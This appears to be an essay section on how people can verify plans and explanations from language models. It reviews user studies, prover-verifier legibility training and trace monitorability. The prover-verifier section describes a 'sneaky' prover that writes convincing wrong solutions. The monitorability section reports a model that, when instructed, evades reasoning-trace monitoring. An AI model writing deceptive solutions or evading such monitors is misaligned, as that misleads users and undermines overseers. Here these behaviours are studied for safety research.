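The capture-the-flag results are less discouraging for this kind of use than they first appear. Participants had to work out unaided what every permitted plan would do, but a model checker could do that if someone wrote down what counts as winning. A U-Define user can also look at a particular plan as well as the rules. Software can't determine, however, whether winning was the wrong aim or whether the user forgot to mention a requirement such as the children's bedtime.

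She also has to notice when a rule she is about to confirm isn't the one she meant, and neither VeriPlan nor U-Define measured how well people do this. An experimenter could plant errors like the missing "cooking" in half of the translated rules and count how many people approve them. Greenman and colleagues' results suggest that people would do better if they saw each rule in plain English, but only if the English was generated from the faulty formula. A language model that also had the original request might write "a snack during the cooking" again, which would hide the error.

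## What changes when a language model writes both the plan and the explanation?

VeriPlan and U-Define gave the user rules that software could test. Most people who ask a language model for a plan get only a written list of steps and perhaps some reasons. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a day trip to Amsterdam, and it picks the 9 o'clock flight instead of the 7 o'clock one. She asks why, and it answers that she couldn't reach the airport in time for the earlier flight.

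If a classical planner had made the choice, she could test this answer by changing the travel time to the airport in the planning model and running the planner again. A language model has no separate entry for the travel time that she could change, only billions of numerical weights.

Model reconciliation therefore can't be applied, because without the system's model, M_R, nobody can work out which of the user's beliefs need correcting. The assistant can give any reason that sounds right. The user can still name a foil by asking for a plan with the 7 o'clock flight, but she has no reason to assume that the assistant will give her the best such plan. Certificates don't help either, because they prove things about a task written in a formal language, and her request is in English.

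What she can read instead is more text from the model, in one of three forms:

- A reasoning trace is the text that the model generates before its answer.
- A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the trace.
- A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer exists.

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the model's reasoning traces rather than the traces themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the form in which users see it, and doesn't treat the trace as a faithful record of the model's computation. It adds that even an accurate or faithful trace can make errors hard for a reader to find.

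### Approving an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise plans of this kind. The study's assistant, which used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer, in a simulated environment. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, chosen so that the assistant's plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three.

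One group of participants could only watch. Another could edit the plan before it ran, a third could approve or change each action as it came up, and a fourth could do both. Everyone stated whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who only watched:

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
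|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones. The difference a − b, which measures how well people tell correct plans from flawed ones, was therefore about 0.01. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were too plausible. The plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

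The mistake in the currency plan was easy to miss because the plan looked complete to anyone who had forgotten that the assistant carried out only one action per step. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, so the assistant skipped one every time. All the participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, and a reader who knew it could have caught the mistake in seconds.

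The researchers counted trust as justified only if the plan had the top rating. By that standard, people were right about the flawed plans 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. The standard is probably too harsh, because the credit card plan was rated 3 but worked in 78% of cases, so most people who trusted it were right about what would happen. The plan for Japan had the top rating but almost always failed, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

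No check of the written plan would have revealed that failure. Across the study, the plan had the top rating in 717 cases, and 235 of those still ended in a wrong result. In nearly all of the 235, the assistant either filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce an action it could carry out. The assistant's plan was a description that the language model had to interpret again at every step, whereas a classical planner's plan is the list of actions itself.

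Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan slightly, from a rating of 2.0 to about 2.3, but made all three correct plans worse, lowering their average ratings from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, where the original plan usually worked, editing reduced the share of correct outcomes from about 92% to 78%. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people were less confident in the plans afterwards.

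Approving each action separately helped most with the trip to Japan, raising the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23%. More than three-quarters of the people who approved each action still got a wrong result, although they had the chance to stop the wrong itinerary.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so the failure rates are out of date, but the results about how people respond to plans may still hold. The more often a model's plans are right, the less a person gains from checking them. The stakes in this experiment were also tiny, with a bonus of five pence for a good plan or a correct result. People might check more carefully if a plan involved a payment from their own account.

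In the flight task, the request mentions a meeting next Wednesday but asks for flights tomorrow. The plan followed the request as written and got the top rating. Unless tomorrow was that Wednesday, a careful user might have distrusted the plan, and the study would have counted her caution as a mistake.

### Does reading the reasoning help?

Reading the model's reasoning might have helped these users if it revealed weaknesses they couldn't see in the plan. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this with exam questions instead of plans. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on what they read. A commander who can't compare 4,096 routes is in a similar position.

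The study had five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. The table adds the difference a − b, in percentage points, to the published figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (a) | Accepted wrong answers (b) | a − b | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
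| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell the difference. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers (a − b) was as large with the trace as with the two-sided arguments. The conclusion fits one-sided arguments a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four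 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

The two-sided arguments do have one advantage, which is that people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. That matters most if following a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the people who saw no explanation could be due to chance. No group did very well. The best groups scored 60%, and guessing would have scored 50% because half of the answers were wrong.

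Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. Their judgements were correct 56% of the time when they rated a trace as helpful and 67% of the time when they rated it as unhelpful. They accepted 87% of the answers in the first case and 36% in the second. Most answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace apparently worked as a warning. Readers may lose that warning if models learn to write smoother traces.

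Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments scored highest, at 83%, and the traces scored lowest, at 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after R1 answered, so they could match R1's actual process only by chance. The ratings therefore failed as a check of faithfulness, which participants had no way to test.

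Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested something closer to faithfulness. They measured which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones, by looking at what would have happened otherwise, and then asked people to pick out the influential steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time. These results suggest that readers are often wrong when they assume one step produced another, as they naturally would on reading "the airport is an hour away, so the 7 o'clock flight won't work."

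The reasoning text that most improves a model may be the hardest for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text as training material. Models trained on R1's traces became the most accurate, but people rated those traces the hardest to predict and understand, and the most tiring to read. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest for people but improved the models least.

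### Training models to write solutions people can check

If clear reasoning doesn't arise by itself, developers could train models to produce it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if people can check it and would notice any errors. In the terms used for plans, they wanted something like an easy validity check. They left aside faithfulness, the separate aim of explaining how the model really reasoned.

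The training involves a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely they are to be correct. The researchers wanted two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

To get there, they repeated the following round several times:

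1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. Instruct the prover, at random, to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should solve the problem, and a sneaky one should write a convincing wrong solution.
3. Reward the prover for solutions that fit its role and convince the verifier.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material.

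In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. A helpful prover's solution that scores 0.8 above average earns +0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it isn't. These signs are reversed for a sneaky prover. Any solution that scores at or below average earns −1. A helpful prover therefore can't do well with a correct solution that is hard for the verifier to follow.

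This is a Stackelberg game, like the one Sreedharan and Bercher used to search for corrections, except that here the verifier moves first and the prover looks for the verifier's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold. The proof assumes a prover that could produce any solution. No real language model can do that, so for real models the proof offers motivation but no guarantee.

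The researchers also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, where the research took place, these people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

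When training included the verifier, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the solutions of the original, weaker model. This main experiment had 75 evaluators and 15,983 judgements, and the researchers excluded four evaluators who did no better than chance. Kirchner and colleagues call it surprising that training against a small program also helps people.

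Training for legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' legible model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions are also a concern. One calculates how much paint an apartment needs by dividing 1,150 square feet by 400, but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the answer is four gallons instead of three. Every other step is valid. In a pilot study, people got worse at spotting such flaws as the model's training went on. Kirchner and colleagues describe that study as potentially flawed. It had only ten evaluators, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the result holds, the training also makes the model good at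 writing wrong solutions that people miss, since the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by splitting the job between two models. One model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. When Kim and Lee reran the original method with the same small models, it got 22.3%. They suggest that this score may have been so low partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

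They didn't test the translations on people, so nobody knows whether people find them easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, which theirs did 99.8% of the time. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translation doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning. A reader who checks it learns whether the answer holds up, but not how the solver reached it. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. In those cases the translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and only the verifier or the reader can catch the error.

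Both methods have been hard to extend to plans because the training needs problems with known answers, a limitation Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. Planning a family holiday, for example, has no known correct answer. For a task with a written planning model, a validator could supply the answers by labelling plans as valid or invalid. Labelling plans as optimal would take an optimal planner, and even a clear explanation couldn't show that no better plan exists unless it contained something like a certificate.

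### Getting a planning model back

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the language model drafted a PDDL file describing the task's facts, preconditions, effects and costs. Validators, certificates and model reconciliation would then all apply again.

How much this helps depends on whether a classical planner or the language model makes the plan. If a classical planner works from the file, the file is the planning model, and an explanation based on it can be faithful. If the language model makes the plan and writes the file separately, the file is one more post-hoc explanation. Software can test whether the plan is valid in the file, and a failed test would show that something is wrong. Passing would show much less, because the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake in each. Even a correct file may not explain a language model's plan, as GPT-5's trouble with renamed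 files suggested.

The language model can also make mistakes when drafting the planning model. U-Define made mistakes when translating single rules, and a full planning model has many more lines to get wrong. The door puzzle illustrates the effect of such errors. The robot can either fetch a key (cost 2), unlock the door (cost 1) and enter (cost 1), or go round by the back entrance (cost 6).

| Error in the drafted model | Plan the planner returns | What happens |
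|---|---|---|
| "Unlock door" no longer requires the key | Unlock door, enter room (cost 2) | The robot gets stuck at the door |
| "Fetch key" wrongly requires an unlocked door | Go round (cost 6) | The robot reaches the room, 2 units more expensively than necessary |

In both cases a validator would accept the plan and a certificate could prove it optimal, because both checks assume the file is correct. The missing precondition will be discovered as soon as the robot tries the door, but the invented one may never be noticed, since the plan works and has a proof of optimality. A person who reads the file might well notice that fetching a key from a hook shouldn't depend on the door. Checking four actions takes a minute, but with 100 she would need to read every line just as carefully, looking for both missing and invented requirements.

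*Bridging the Gap* instead infers preconditions from how the system behaves in sampled situations, so it doesn't rely on the system's description of itself. But it needs a simulator, which is rarely available for everyday requests.

### How much the reasoning text reveals

AI companies also use reasoning traces for oversight. Software scans what a model writes while it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can omit many causes of an action and still reveal serious misbehaviour.

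OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that this model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its reasoning text, and that text is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests it behaved better overall than its predecessor. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

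Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are alarmed by a design feature of Astra, mainly because other companies may copy it and take it further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on this.

This mostly affects what someone deciding whether to approve a plan can conclude when the trace mentions no problems. Such a trace was never strong evidence that the plan was sound, and it is becoming weaker evidence. A trace that does mention a problem is still worth reading.

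### What people can still check in a long task

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions to organize a conference. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take a person more than an hour. Checking a random 40 would take under seven minutes, but if only one of the 400 actions was wrong, the person would have just a one in ten chance of finding it.

Part of the validity check now happens automatically as the agent carries out the plan. If it tries to book a full hotel, it gets an error message, which shows that a precondition failed. The user can check whether the agent reached the goal by looking at the results, such as whether the hotel has reserved 60 rooms for the right nights and under the right name. This takes a few minutes regardless of how many actions the agent took, provided she can list what the results should be.

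But some mistakes need to be caught before the agent acts. If 12 of the 400 actions are payments, cancellations or messages to speakers, she could approve those in two minutes before they happen. She would catch a payment to the wrong hotel, but she might miss a payment for the wrong week if the agent had misread the date much earlier and used the wrong date consistently since. He and colleagues suggest simulating the task first, so that people can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. They also suggest showing the intended action next to each step of the plan. In the currency task, this would have put one transaction beside a step that called for two.

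The accuracy check is affected least, because it never depended on how the planner worked. The user can look up the hotel's price or the date of a public holiday herself. Her main difficulty is knowing which facts the agent relied on. A list from the agent helps even if it is incomplete, because she can check each item independently.

A user usually can't verify that a plan is optimal. Without a written list of possible actions and their costs, nobody can say what all the valid plans are, so no program can prove that one is the best. The user can ask for alternatives or give the same task to another agent but, as with foils, she learns little unless a better plan turns up.

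The user who wanted to go to Amsterdam can check whether the explanation is faithful by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the plan changes. She could start a new conversation, mention that she is staying at the airport hotel, and make the same request. If the assistant still picks the 9 o'clock flight, the journey to the airport can't have been the whole reason. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so she should try each version several times. That takes a few minutes for one flight, but every trial for the conference would mean another 400 actions, and the hotel would already have her booking from the first trial.
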